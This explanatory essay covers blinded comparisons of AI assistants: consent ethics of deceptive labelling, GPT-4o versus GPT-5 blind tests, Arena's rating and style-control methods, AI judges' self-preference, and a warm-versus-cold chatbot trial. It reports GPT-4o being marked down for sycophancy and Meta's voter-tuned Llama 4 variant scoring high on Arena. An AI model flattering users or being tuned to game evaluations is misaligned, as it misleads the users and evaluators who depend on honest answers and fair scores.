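Participants in a sham-controlled trial know they may get a sham, and the researchers withhold only whether they did. In a balanced placebo design, researchers tell two of the four groups something false. A frequently cited article on the method argues that the design involves no more deception than any study with placebos. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, reject that defence because withholding information is different from lying. People who don't know that a study involves lying also can't decide whether they want to take part in such a study.

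Their solution is "authorised deception". Before people agree to take part, the consent form tells them that the researchers have deliberately misdescribed some aspects of the study, but not which ones. It also states that an ethics committee has confirmed its description of the main risks is accurate, and that the researchers will explain everything at the end.

Warning participants that they may be misled could make them suspicious and spoil the results. In one experiment that Miller and colleagues describe, researchers warned half of 68 psychology students that they might be deliberately misinformed, but this made no difference to the students' answers. That is only mildly reassuring, since psychology students often expect tricks anyway. Morabito and colleagues were less open in their chatbot experiment. They told participants in the consent form that they would use a language model and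 have their conversations analysed, but revealed the false descriptions only afterwards.

The American Psychological Association allows deception only when the study is valuable enough to justify it and no workable alternative exists. Researchers studying AI assistants can often avoid deception by telling some people the systems' names and hiding the names from others, much as Parshakov and colleagues did. In the invented example, people who don't know the names would put A ahead by 0.2, and people who do would put it ahead by 1.0. The difference, 0.8, is the effect of the names. This method works only if users can't recognise the systems from their style. It also can't show what would happen if B carried A's name, so a company that wants to know whether rebranding its cheaper assistant would satisfy people still needs false labels.

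### Running the test

1. Decide which groups the question requires. One assistant under two names is enough to measure the effect of the name. To find out how much of an existing gap comes from the name and how much from the system, use all four combinations or the version with hidden names.

2. Choose tasks in which a mistake does no harm. Telling people that a weak assistant is a strong one may lead them to trust wrong answers, which is acceptable for funny phrases but not for real contracts or medical questions.

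3. Get approval from an ethics committee, and put the warning about misdescription in the consent form. Miller and colleagues are most concerned about doctors who deceive their own patients, because patients need to be able to trust what their doctors tell them. A manager who misleads her own staff about a tool they depend on creates a similar problem, so a company would do better to recruit outside volunteers.

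4. Write descriptions that differ only in what the test is about. If one page mentions a high price and the other doesn't, the result will cover price as well as name. Real names are necessary to measure the effect of a real reputation, while invented ones such as GREGALE are better for testing star ratings or words like "new". Then remove anything that contradicts the description, including the assistant's own answer when someone asks what it is.

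5. Assign people to groups at random. If everyone tries more than one version, vary the order.

6. Check that people have taken in the description. In the online follow-up to the letter-flashing experiment, a negative description of the AI had much less effect on people who didn't have to answer questions about it. Morabito and colleagues required participants to pass a three-question check before starting. Passing such a check shows only that people read the description, so also ask at the end whether they believed it, before telling them the truth. Keep the doubters in the main analysis, since a false description may attract more doubt than a true one and removing doubters would make the groups unequal.

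7. Ask what people expect after they have read the description and before they use the assistant. Ask for their ratings afterwards, and have someone who doesn't know the groups grade the work. Name the main comparison in advance. To find out whether a description still matters after use, that comparison should be between ratings after use, with the same mix of true systems under each description.

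8. Debrief everyone as soon as possible, and no later than the end of data collection. Tell participants which assistant they really used, what was false and why, and let them withdraw their data. Someone who has spent an hour with an oversold model may otherwise go home and rely on it.

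## Running a blinded comparison of AI assistants

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed its older models, including the popular GPT-4o, from ChatGPT's menu. Users began complaining almost at once. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes people whose work routines had been disrupted and others who felt they had lost a companion. One Reddit user, whose post received 10,000 upvotes, credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. VentureBeat quotes other users who found GPT-5 cold and robotic. Within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back.

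The complaints show that people were unhappy, but they are poor evidence that GPT-5 gave worse answers. Users knew which model they had lost, the change came without warning, and some suspected that ChatGPT's new automatic switching was sending their questions to cheaper models. Any of this could have made them think less of a good answer.

A blinded comparison removes these influences. People see two answers to the same request, without names, and say which they prefer.

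### The procedure

1. Sample prompts from real use. Draw them at random from what the intended users asked over the past month or so, after removing private details. People who make up test prompts can easily favour one side, and the choice of topic matters a great deal. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, compared GPT-4 with Llama 2, a model from Meta, using 30 prompts on each of several topics and another AI model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97 per cent of the time on programming games in Python, but only 53 per cent on film recommendations.

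2. Send each prompt to both systems under the same instructions. They should have the same standing instructions, tools and saved information about the user, or the test will partly compare settings. Collect both sets of answers in the same period and record the exact version of each model, because companies sometimes change the model behind a name.

3. Strip the names. Delete any mention of the model or its maker, and leave out prompts that ask for it. This keeps reputation out of the vote, though voters may still recognise a model by its manner.

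4. Randomise the sides afresh for every prompt. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), from a public site that collects blind votes on AI models, reports that voters in one kind of comparison favoured whichever answer was on the left. If GPT-4o were always on the left, this habit would look like a preference for GPT-4o. Reshuffling also stops a voter who has decided that "A is the chatty one" from carrying that idea into the next round.

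5. Match length limits and delivery speed. Generate both answers before showing either, then display them together. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, found that models that reason at length before answering win fewer votes than other models with the same test scores, and attributes this to the wait. Speed can also give a model away. A buyer who cares about speed can time the systems separately.

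6. Allow ties, and offer "both are bad" as a separate option. Without them, voters who see no difference have to pick at random, which adds noise. Ties can also reflect the question more than the models. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found them more common on very easy questions and on questions with objective answers. A high share of "both are bad" may mean that the buyer should choose neither.

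7. Fix the number of trials in advance. Suppose someone plans to cast 20 votes but stops as soon as her favourite is five ahead. If she has no real preference, she will still reach that lead 26 per cent of the time, which is twice the chance of finding her favourite at least five ahead after all 20. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 60:40 preference, a team needs about 200 votes that aren't ties, and for 55:45 it needs nearly 800. Votes from one person tend to resemble each other, so 200 people voting once are more informative than 20 people voting ten times.

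8. Reveal the names only after the vote. A voter who learns the names earlier may revise her choice to match what she thinks of the company. A script or an uninvolved colleague should hold the key, so that nobody who deals with the voters can drop a hint.

### Two blind tests of GPT-4o and GPT-5

Soon after GPT-5's release, an anonymous developer put a site online for blind voting between GPT-5 and GPT-4o. According to VentureBeat, visitors chose 5, 10 or 20 rounds, picked between two unlabelled answers to the same prompt in each round, and at the end the site showed them which model they had favoured. The developer used GPT-5 without its "thinking" mode and told both models to write short answers without formatting, because voters could otherwise tell them apart too easily. This improved the blinding but removed part of the difference people were arguing about, since many of GPT-4o's admirers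 liked its more expansive style.

Among users who posted their results on social media, a slight majority preferred GPT-5. This is weak evidence because users chose whether to take part and whether to post, and those with a surprising result may have been more or less eager to share it. Short runs are also very noisy. In a run of 10 choices, someone with no preference has about a one-in-three chance of picking the same model at least 7 times.

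Surge AI, which sells human evaluation and training data to AI companies, ran and paid for a more careful test. It has an interest in showing that human judges notice things automatic tests miss, but no obvious interest in which of two OpenAI models wins.

Surge had 490 paid evaluators hold 850 conversations. For each one, the evaluator wrote a prompt on a topic where personality matters, such as sensitive life advice, venting or casual chat. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both replied, labeled "Model A" and "Model B", and Surge assigned the labels at random for every conversation. The evaluator rated each model on 13 criteria, including tone and emotional intelligence, gave written reasons, and chose an overall winner. Each conversation took more than 50 minutes on average.

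Surge calls the study double-blind, but says only that the evaluators didn't know which model was which. It doesn't mention matching length, formatting or speed. Both model names it used ended in "latest", a label that companies can move to a newer version, so anyone repeating the study later might test different models.

Evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48 per cent of conversations and GPT-5 in 43 per cent, and 9 per cent were ties. Surge calls this a slight preference for GPT-4o in one place and a "clear preference" in another, but the numbers don't establish a clear preference. Without the ties, GPT-4o won about 408 of 774 conversations, or 52.7 per cent. If evaluators had no overall preference, the standard error of that share (the typical size of a chance deviation from 50 per cent) would be 1.8 percentage points. The result is about 1.5 standard errors from even, and chance would produce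 a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 13 per cent of the time.

The 95 per cent interval for GPT-4o's share runs from 49.2 to 56.2 per cent. Rounding in the published percentages doesn't change the conclusion, since even the most favourable rounding puts the share only 1.8 standard errors above 50 per cent. The real uncertainty is probably a little larger, because many evaluators judged more than one conversation. Surge would have needed about 2,700 votes, not counting ties, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true share of 52.7 per cent.

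Even so, hiding the names did not make the taste for GPT-4o disappear. If people had missed only a familiar name, GPT-5 should have done at least as well as GPT-4o and perhaps much better, but the interval almost rules out a GPT-5 lead on these topics. One evaluator said that GPT-4o felt like a friend who sensed how she was feeling, while others disliked its flattery. Evaluators marked GPT-4o down for sycophancy (excessive praise and agreement) in 9 per cent of cases, compared with 2 per cent for GPT-5. Surge left out technical prompts, which probably helped GPT-4o because GPT-5 is much stronger at mathematics and coding.

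A nearly even split can mean that most people can hardly tell two models apart, or that the public is divided into two camps with strong, opposite tastes. The written reasons suggest two camps, but people can give detailed reasons for an arbitrary choice. Repeated votes by the same person would distinguish these possibilities, but Surge's evaluators averaged fewer than two conversations each. Neither test singled out the people who had complained. A more direct test would recruit people who say they prefer GPT-4o and count how often each person picks it in repeated blind comparisons.

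### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena, continuously runs blind comparisons of AI models. Visitors type any prompt, receive answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one of them, "tie" or "both are bad". If they are undecided, they can keep chatting before they vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names immediately after the vote, and votes cast when the names were visible don't count towards the ranking. Arena earns money by selling evaluations to AI companies and other businesses.

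To turn the votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every AI model a single number for its strength. If model A has rating *a* and model B has rating *b*, the probability that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)).

Models with equal ratings each have a 50 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one. A computer searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. The formula can also predict results between models that have never been compared. If A beats B in 60 per cent of votes, A is about 70 points ahead. If B beats C equally often, the formula puts A 140 points ahead of C and predicts that A will beat C 69 per cent of the time. This assumes that a single number can describe a model's strength, so the prediction will be wrong if C's style appeals to people who dislike A's.

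Only differences between ratings have meaning. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o scores 1,078 in a worked example in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published rating code, but it scored 1,440 on the company's main leaderboard in October 2025.

That leaderboard is a larger check on Surge's result. LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* gave GPT-4o 1,440 points from about 40,000 votes. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had 1,437, effectively a draw. GPT-5 Chat, the version Surge tested, was in tenth place. Under the ranking method that Chiang and colleagues describe, a model's place is one more than the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own, so nine models were clearly ahead of GPT-5 Chat. GPT-4o was almost certainly one of them, because it had the fifth-highest score and a large number of votes. Blind voters probably did prefer GPT-4o to GPT-5 Chat, then, though Surge's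 sample was too small to establish it. Surge's 52.7 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 19 points on the leaderboard's scale.

Arena has changed its methods repeatedly to protect the blinding and the statistics. It now uses an AI classifier to find and discard conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its identity, which account for less than 4 per cent of votes. It removes about another 10 per cent because the prompts are heavily repeated, and it excludes voters whose choices look arbitrary. It gives less weight to frequent comparisons so that popular models don't dominate the calculation. Since May 2026 it has also counted votes from blind comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats. These votes showed the bias towards the left-hand answer, and a bias towards models from the same company as the one the user had been chatting with. Arena estimates and subtracts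 both biases, and also adjusts ratings for response style.

Blind votes measure preference better than accuracy. Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to judge 160 of the comparisons again without seeing the assistants' names, checking facts with a search engine. The students agreed with the original voters 73 to 83 per cent of the time and with each other 79 to 90 per cent. The researchers attributed most of the gap to voters making mistakes or missing factual errors. In July 2026 Arena added a ranking that also accounts for accuracy, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026).

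Blinding doesn't stop people's standards from changing. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on fixed versions of models. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Individual voters became harsher over time, so newcomers can't explain the whole rise. Harder prompts could explain some of it, although adjusting for the prompts' recorded difficulty and language hardly changed the figure. In 2024, when voters cast most of these votes, the stronger model's share of wins stayed level.

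A company that has staff score one assistant in March and another in June may be unfair to the second, even if it hides the names. Asking people to choose between the two assistants' answers side by side avoids most of this problem.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) raised a more serious objection to Arena, which is that some companies could test several unreleased variants in private and disclose only the results they liked. The highest of several noisy scores is usually partly due to luck, as in regression to the mean. If ten equally good variants each have a standard error of 5 points, the top scorer will look about 8 points better than it is, on average. Arena replied by defending the platform's integrity and explaining that it shows the strongest models more often, whoever made them. Since September 2025 it has labeled a model's score "preliminary" if the company first tested the model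 anonymously, and it keeps the label until enough new votes arrive after release to reduce the effect of early luck.

### Blind votes on the models of 2026

By 22 November 2026, Arena's text ranking covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points (Arena, 2026). The fifteenth model had 1,493, and under the ranking's formula that 34-point gap gives Gemini 4 Carbon a 55 per cent chance of winning a vote between the two. A typical task costs about one cent with MiMo-V2.6-Pro and five with Gemini 4 Carbon. MiMo-V2.6-Pro had 1,481 points and would win about 43 per cent of votes against Gemini 4 Carbon. GPT-4o was 101st, ahead of GPT-5 at high reasoning (113th) and GPT-5 Chat (126th).

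The leading models are therefore hard to tell apart in everyday chat, at least for the average Arena voter. They may differ more on long or difficult work, where a single vote on a chat answer is less informative. In June 2026, Arena added a ranking for longer tasks, based on votes and other evidence such as retries and file downloads.

An average over many voters is also weak evidence about any one person. Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. Caoui found that people's tastes differ mainly over style, such as tone and wordiness, and that the features people value depend on the task. Models that do well on coding tests win more votes on coding prompts but fewer on writing and casual conversation. A person can learn more about which assistant suits her by testing them on her own prompts.

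### Testing your own preference

One person can run a blind test in an afternoon, with help from a friend or a short script.

1. Choose two assistants and write down which one you expect to prefer. Copy at least 20 recent prompts from your own history, taking every third one, say, so that you don't pick favourites.
2. Have the friend put each prompt to both assistants in a fresh chat with the same settings, delete any names, and toss a coin to decide which answer goes on the left. The friend pastes the answers into one document in the same font, keeps the key and leaves the room.
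3. Vote on every pair before seeing any names. Note how sure you are and which assistant you think wrote each answer.
4. Set ties aside and continue until you have 20 votes that aren't ties, up to a limit of perhaps 40 prompts. This doesn't bias the result, because the stopping point doesn't depend on which assistant is ahead. If you reach the limit first, the two are probably close enough for you to choose on price.

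The table shows how often a voter with no preference would get results at least as good as these by chance. The last column shows how often a voter who really prefers her favourite's answer 70 per cent of the time would get them.

| Wins for the favourite | By chance, favourite named beforehand | By chance, either assistant | With a true 70 per cent preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 17% | 34% | 65% |
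| 9 of 10 | 1% | 2% | 15% |
| 15 of 20 | 2% | 4% | 42% |
| 27 of 40 | 2% | 4% | 70% |

Seven wins out of ten is therefore weak evidence, although it feels convincing, while 15 out of 20 is fairly strong. The third column applies to someone who didn't name a favourite in advance, because a win for the other side would have impressed her just as much.

A score below 15 doesn't prove that she has no preference. Even if she prefers one assistant 70 per cent of the time, it will fall short of 15 wins more often than not. But a score of 11 to 9 does make a strong preference unlikely, since someone who prefers one assistant 80 per cent of the time would choose it 11 times or fewer in only about 1 per cent of such comparisons.

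Mixing tasks can hide a real preference. If she prefers one assistant for spreadsheets and the other for difficult emails, her votes may split evenly. If both tasks matter to her, she should test them separately, although this doubles the number of votes she needs.

### Memory, long use and attachment

People who loved GPT-4o could reasonably object that none of these tests measures what they lost. Voting on one answer takes a few minutes, whereas they had used GPT-4o for months, learned how to get good results from it, and in some cases confided in it daily. Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular AI models felt stronger than their attachment to earlier technology. A short test could also overrate a model, since people may enjoy flattery at first but find it irritating after a few weeks.

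This is a good objection to short trials, but blinded use can last much longer. A team could build a plain chat app that connects to either model and have each person use one for two weeks and then the other for two weeks. The order should be random because people's standards may rise during the month. The app would give both models the same saved notes about the user, such as her dog's name and her deadline. At the end, she would choose which model to keep before learning which one it was. The team should also start each period with an empty chat history, because Arena found that models have an advantage when they continue a conversation begun by another model from the same company.

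Alternating more often would reveal individual tastes. Suppose someone switches assistants every week for ten weeks and, at the end of each pair of weeks, says which she preferred. If she were only guessing, she would have about a 3 per cent chance of picking her previously named favourite all five times. Such a trial takes far more time and effort than an afternoon of votes. Some people will drop out, and everyone has much longer to work out which model they are using.

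Even a long blind trial can't measure attachment to GPT-4o itself. If a user values talking to the same GPT-4o that helped her through a bad winter, hiding the name takes that away, however good the imitation. Her preference may be sincere and stable even if she couldn't pick out its answers blind. A company can use a blind trial to learn whether a new model's answers would satisfy her, but not how much she would mind the replacement.

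When OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that feedback about warmth had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share doesn't measure blind preference, because people often stay with the default model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that users were protesting again, partly because they found the newer model cold. They had had six months to get used to the alternatives by then, so surprise at a sudden change probably doesn't fully explain their reaction.

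## Separating style from substance once names are hidden

Hiding the names in a blind vote conceals each assistant's reputation but not its style. In a good sham-surgery trial, both groups go through the same surgical ritual, so its effect cancels out when researchers compare them. The effect of style doesn't cancel out in a blind vote because each assistant has its own. One answer may be six confident paragraphs with headings and a compliment on the question, while the other is two plain sentences that admit a doubt. A voter can prefer the long one for any of those features, even if the short one is correct.

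Tone seems to matter in practice. In April 2025 Arena's operators had an AI model classify the tone of past answers. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and negative ones 78 per cent. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones slightly more often than not, which Arena attributes to users who ask a chatbot to "roast" them. But these win rates aren't adjusted for model strength, so if stronger models also gave more positive answers, some of those wins had nothing to do with tone.

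Researchers can separate style from content by adjusting the ratings for style, rewriting the answers so that they differ only in style or only in content, or measuring a later result that style alone can't produce.

### Adjusting the ratings

Arena's ordinary rating formula predicts a vote from the two models' ratings, *a* and *b*. Style control, which the site's founders introduced in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), adds a bonus *s* for the style of the particular answers. The probability that A wins becomes

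1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a* − *s*)/400)), where *s* = *c*₁*z*₁ + *c*₂*z*₂ + *c*₃*z*₃ + *c*₄*z*₄.

Each *z* measures how far A's answer exceeds B's on one feature: length, headings, lists or bold type. For length it is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

rescaled so that the four features are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Length is counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an extra 20 tokens hardly matter between answers of 500 and 520 (a value of 0.02 before rescaling) but matter a lot between answers of 20 and 40 (0.33). A computer then searches for the ratings and the four weights, *c*₁ to *c*₄, that together make the recorded votes most probable.

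Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249 on LMSYS's scale, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headings and bold type. That is about 43 points on the leaderboard's scale. If length is measured in standard deviations, as is usual, a model whose answer is one standard deviation longer should win 56 per cent of votes against an equally rated model.

The adjustment changed the ranking of August 2024 considerably, although the leader, a version of GPT-4o, kept its place.

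| Place in the ranking | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Rankings exaggerate the changes, because many models had nearly equal scores and a few points could move a model several places. In the table, Claude 3 Opus ranks fourteenth, tenth or eighth, depending on what the analyst counts as style. Formatted answers also tend to be longer, so an adjustment for formatting alone captures some of the effect of length, and the votes don't show which version is right.

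A more basic problem is that the votes are observational. Roughly, the calculation estimates the effect of length from how a model's results change when it writes more than usual against the same opponent. A model may write more because it is padding, or because it is working through a hard problem step by step, which also makes the answer more likely to be right. LMSYS gives the second case as an example of what its method can't account for. The weight for length therefore includes some credit for good reasoning, and the adjustment removes that credit from every model that writes at length.

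Style control also can't adjust for features that nobody has measured. LMArena later added tone and the number of emoji, but the formula still doesn't separate confident wrong answers from confident right ones, or flattery from earned praise. The same weights may not suit every use either. In August 2025, LMArena noticed that style affected votes differently for answers based on web searches, and stopped adjusting that ranking by default.

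### Meta's two Mavericks

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which went straight to second place on the Arena. The announcement attributed the score of 1,417 to an "experimental chat version", which was a different model from the one Meta had released. Willison, in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, at first missed this detail. Tsai (2025), in *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks*, quotes a press report that Meta's materials described the Arena version as "optimized for conversationality".

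LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes, with the prompts and answers. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference. When LMArena tested the released Maverick, it came 32nd.

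The blinding worked. Voters didn't know they were reading a Meta model, and they did prefer its answers. Meta's head of generative AI denied a separate accusation, that the company had trained its models on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, was blunter when he left the company. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes him as saying that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

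Style control moved the experimental Maverick only from second to fifth. If its lead over the released version had come entirely from length and formatting, the adjustment should have lowered it much further. Warmth and emoji, which the adjustment ignored at the time, may explain some of the remaining lead, and LMArena listed the experimental version among the models that dropped when it also adjusted for tone. The experimental version may also have given more useful answers. The votes aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

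Arena has since tightened its rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a company that wants a public score before its model's general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. This protects buyers from a switch, but a company can still tune its released model to please voters, and it may still test several variants privately before choosing one.

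### Rewriting the answers

An experiment avoids the main weakness of style control because the researcher decides which answers are long or warm. LMSYS named randomised trials of length and formatting as its next step.

In an invented example, assistant A beats assistant B in 60 per cent of blind votes. An editor then rewrites every answer in the same plain format, keeping all the facts and advice, and a new group of voters prefers A only 52 per cent of the time. A's lead on the Arena's scale has fallen from 70 points to 14, so presentation accounted for most of the lead. The editor must not know which assistant wrote each answer, and a second person should check that the editor hasn't added, removed or changed any facts.

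It is hard to rewrite answers in a common style without changing their substance. Cutting an answer from 400 words to 150 nearly always removes content. Evening out how confident the answers sound also changes the substance, because "this is certainly a spider bite" and "this may be a spider bite" are different claims. If an AI model does the rewriting, it may silently correct mistakes or give every answer a style that favors one assistant. An easier method is to tell both assistants to write briefly and without formatting, as the developer of the blind GPT-4o and GPT-5 site did, but the test then measures how well each works under that instruction.

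The reverse experiment keeps the style and damages the content. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and AI models compare answers with deliberate flaws, and found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. A team can check its own voters the same way, by planting a clear error in one of two otherwise identical answers and counting how often people choose the correct one. If they do so about half the time, their votes on that kind of question don't measure accuracy, however many the team collects.

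### When the judges are AI models

Many teams now use AI models as judges to save money. Hiding the names from such a judge does little to remove its bias towards its own outputs.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, gave 620 questions from practising American doctors to eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers from best to worst, with the names hidden and the order randomised.

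A judge may rank its own answer first because that answer is the best, so Ansari and colleagues compared different judges' rankings of the same answer. If the seven outside judges place an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it places it second, the model's self-preference is two positions. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99 per cent of its rivals' answers, but the other judges also ranked them highly, so its self-preference was only about one position. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest self-preference, at nearly three positions. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 positions on average.

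For 200 of the questions, the researchers ran the ranking again with the true names on display.

| Same 200 questions | Average self-preference, in positions |
|---|---|
| Names hidden | 1.240 |
| Names shown | 1.15 |
| Change | −0.094 (95 per cent interval −0.148 to −0.040) |

Showing the names reduced the bias by about 8 per cent. The remaining bias must come from something in the answers themselves, perhaps a familiar style, a preferred kind of evidence or a shared idea of what a good answer contains. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. Dropping the scoring criteria made no real difference either (1.26 positions on a sample of 100 questions). No one yet knows which judges were closest to the truth, because the doctors' review was still incomplete.

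Names can affect AI judges. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had three older models judge 30 short blog posts with no labels, true labels and false labels. Claude chose its own posts as best 47 per cent of the time without labels, 60 per cent when they carried its name and 18 per cent when they carried Gemini's. The experiment was small, with only ten topics, but a shift that large is hard to dismiss. A true name may add little to a judge's existing preference for a text, while a false one may work against that preference. The medical experiment used only true names, so it couldn't show this difference.

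A team that uses AI judges should still hide the names, and should not let a model judge answers from its own maker's models. Ansari and colleagues recommend using judges from several makers, which reduces favouritism but not a taste that all the judges share. In the medical experiment, an answer twice as long ranked about 1.3 places better. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025) found that AI judges' preferences didn't correlate with more concrete measures of how well models behaved. A ranking that Arena launched in July 2026 may have the same problem, because it is scored by programs trained on millions of users' votes, and a program that learns to predict votes will presumably learn the voters' taste in style too.

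### Measuring something that style can't produce

The surest way to separate substance from style is to measure a result that a pleasant manner can't produce alone. This could be whether a spreadsheet formula gives the right totals, whether a customer writes again about the same problem after using a customer-service assistant, or whether a tutor's student can solve a new problem next week without help. The team still has to assign people to assistants at random, because otherwise one assistant may score better just because its customers were easier to help.

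Such measures need as much scrutiny as votes. Arena's ranking for longer tasks includes a score for how well a model responds to correction. Until September 2026, this score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. Arena changed the score to count every turn it could judge, and less than two weeks later it revised its measure of command-line errors for a similar reason.

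A month-long trial of friendly and unfriendly chatbots shows how far an immediate rating can differ from a later outcome. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults, 89 per cent of whom completed the study. Each person talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. All the chatbots ran on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and the researchers made them warmer or colder by adjusting the model's internal activity as it wrote, without any written instruction. The five versions ranged from one that joked, confided and claimed feelings to one that was formal and avoided any relationship. An earlier test with 297 people had confirmed that the adjustment changed the chatbot's manner and barely affected the coherence of its answers.

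| Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding versions | Difference (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|
| How engaging, 0–100 | 7.4 (5.4 to 9.5) |
| How likeable, 0–100 | 5.4 (3.4 to 7.5) |
| How helpful, 0–100 | 0.2 (−1.9 to 2.3) |
| Mood straight after a conversation, percentage points | 2.5 (1.4 to 3.7) |
| Emotional health after a month, standard deviations | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health after a month, standard deviations | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |

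People enjoyed the warmer versions more and were in a slightly better mood after using them. After a month, though, they were no less depressed, anxious or lonely than users of the colder versions, and the intervals were narrow enough to rule out all but very small benefits. People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, partly because users of the cold versions had come to like those more. A blind vote after one conversation would have measured the warm style's appeal when it was strongest.

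Unlike the other self-reported measures, helpfulness didn't rise with warmth. People could apparently enjoy a chatbot more without thinking it more useful, so asking about enjoyment and usefulness separately may already remove some of the influence of style, which a single "which do you prefer?" question can't do.

The trial also shows that some later outcomes are poor measures of benefit. Users of the warm versions felt sadder when their conversations ended and were keener to seek AI companionship in future (both by 6 points), although the chatbot had not measurably improved their health. A company that treats return visits as proof of benefit could therefore be measuring attachment. More warmth did not always make the chatbot more attractive, since people liked the moderately warm version best.

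These results compare warm chatbots with cold ones, so they can't show whether either is better than no chatbot. Talking to an assigned chatbot for ten minutes a day also differs from confiding in one the person chose. The later discussion of the relief that shams bring considers whether a brief lift in mood is worth having for its own sake.

### How firm the preferences are

All these methods assume that voters have a preference to measure. Psychologists have tested this by secretly switching what people chose. In the original experiment, people picked the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while looking at the face they had rejected. They noticed only 13 per cent of the switches.

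Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated this with chatbot answers. Fifty online workers read pairs of answers, chose the better one and then wrote down why. In four of each person's trials, the page where they wrote their reason presented the rejected answer as their choice. People missed 91 per cent of these 200 switches (95 per cent interval 86 to 94), and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

One participant judged answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that explained the link with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised that answer as specific and accurate.

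This should lower confidence in voters' written reasons, including the detailed ones in Surge's comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5, but it is weaker evidence that the votes themselves are arbitrary. The workers were judging old answers to strangers' questions, with nothing at stake. Many of the pairs may have been close to a toss-up, since the workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 per cent of the time. They also couldn't see the two answers side by side when they gave their reasons. Some noticed more than they reported, perhaps because paid workers don't bother to complain about what looks like a glitch. In all, 40 per cent showed some awareness of the switching, and some of the written reasons fitted the answer the person had originally chosen.

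Someone who has used GPT-4o for months on her own problems may well have firmer tastes than this. To find out, she could have her friend show her ten pairs from the previous section's afternoon test again a week later, with the sides reshuffled. If she were choosing at random, she would have only about a 1 per cent chance of matching her earlier choice on nine or more. If she matches on five or six, her votes on those pairs were mostly noise, and adjusting for style won't reveal a preference in them.

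### When style is part of the help

Length and formatting are sometimes what the user needs, though style control treats them as distractions. Numbered steps help someone changing a tyre more than the same facts in a paragraph. A frightened patient may take in a diagnosis only if the explanation is gentle. The AI judges ranked longer medical answers higher, but completeness was one of the criteria, and some of the extra length probably contained information a doctor would want.

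Removing the whole effect of length can therefore penalise a model for being thorough. Suppose a model's answers are typically one standard deviation longer than its rivals', and half the resulting advantage comes from useful detail. With the 2024 weight, style control would subtract 43 points when it should subtract about 22. In November 2026 only 34 points separated the first model in Arena's text ranking from the fifteenth, so an error of about 21 points could move a model many places.

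An adjusted rating estimates which model would win if both wrote answers of the same length and format. This is useful to a buyer who will set the length and format herself, for example by telling the assistant to reply in three sentences. If her staff will use the assistant without such instructions, the unadjusted vote is closer to what they will experience. Both are worth checking, because a model that leads on only one probably owes its position to presentation. She can then read some of its answers and decide whether the presentation helps.

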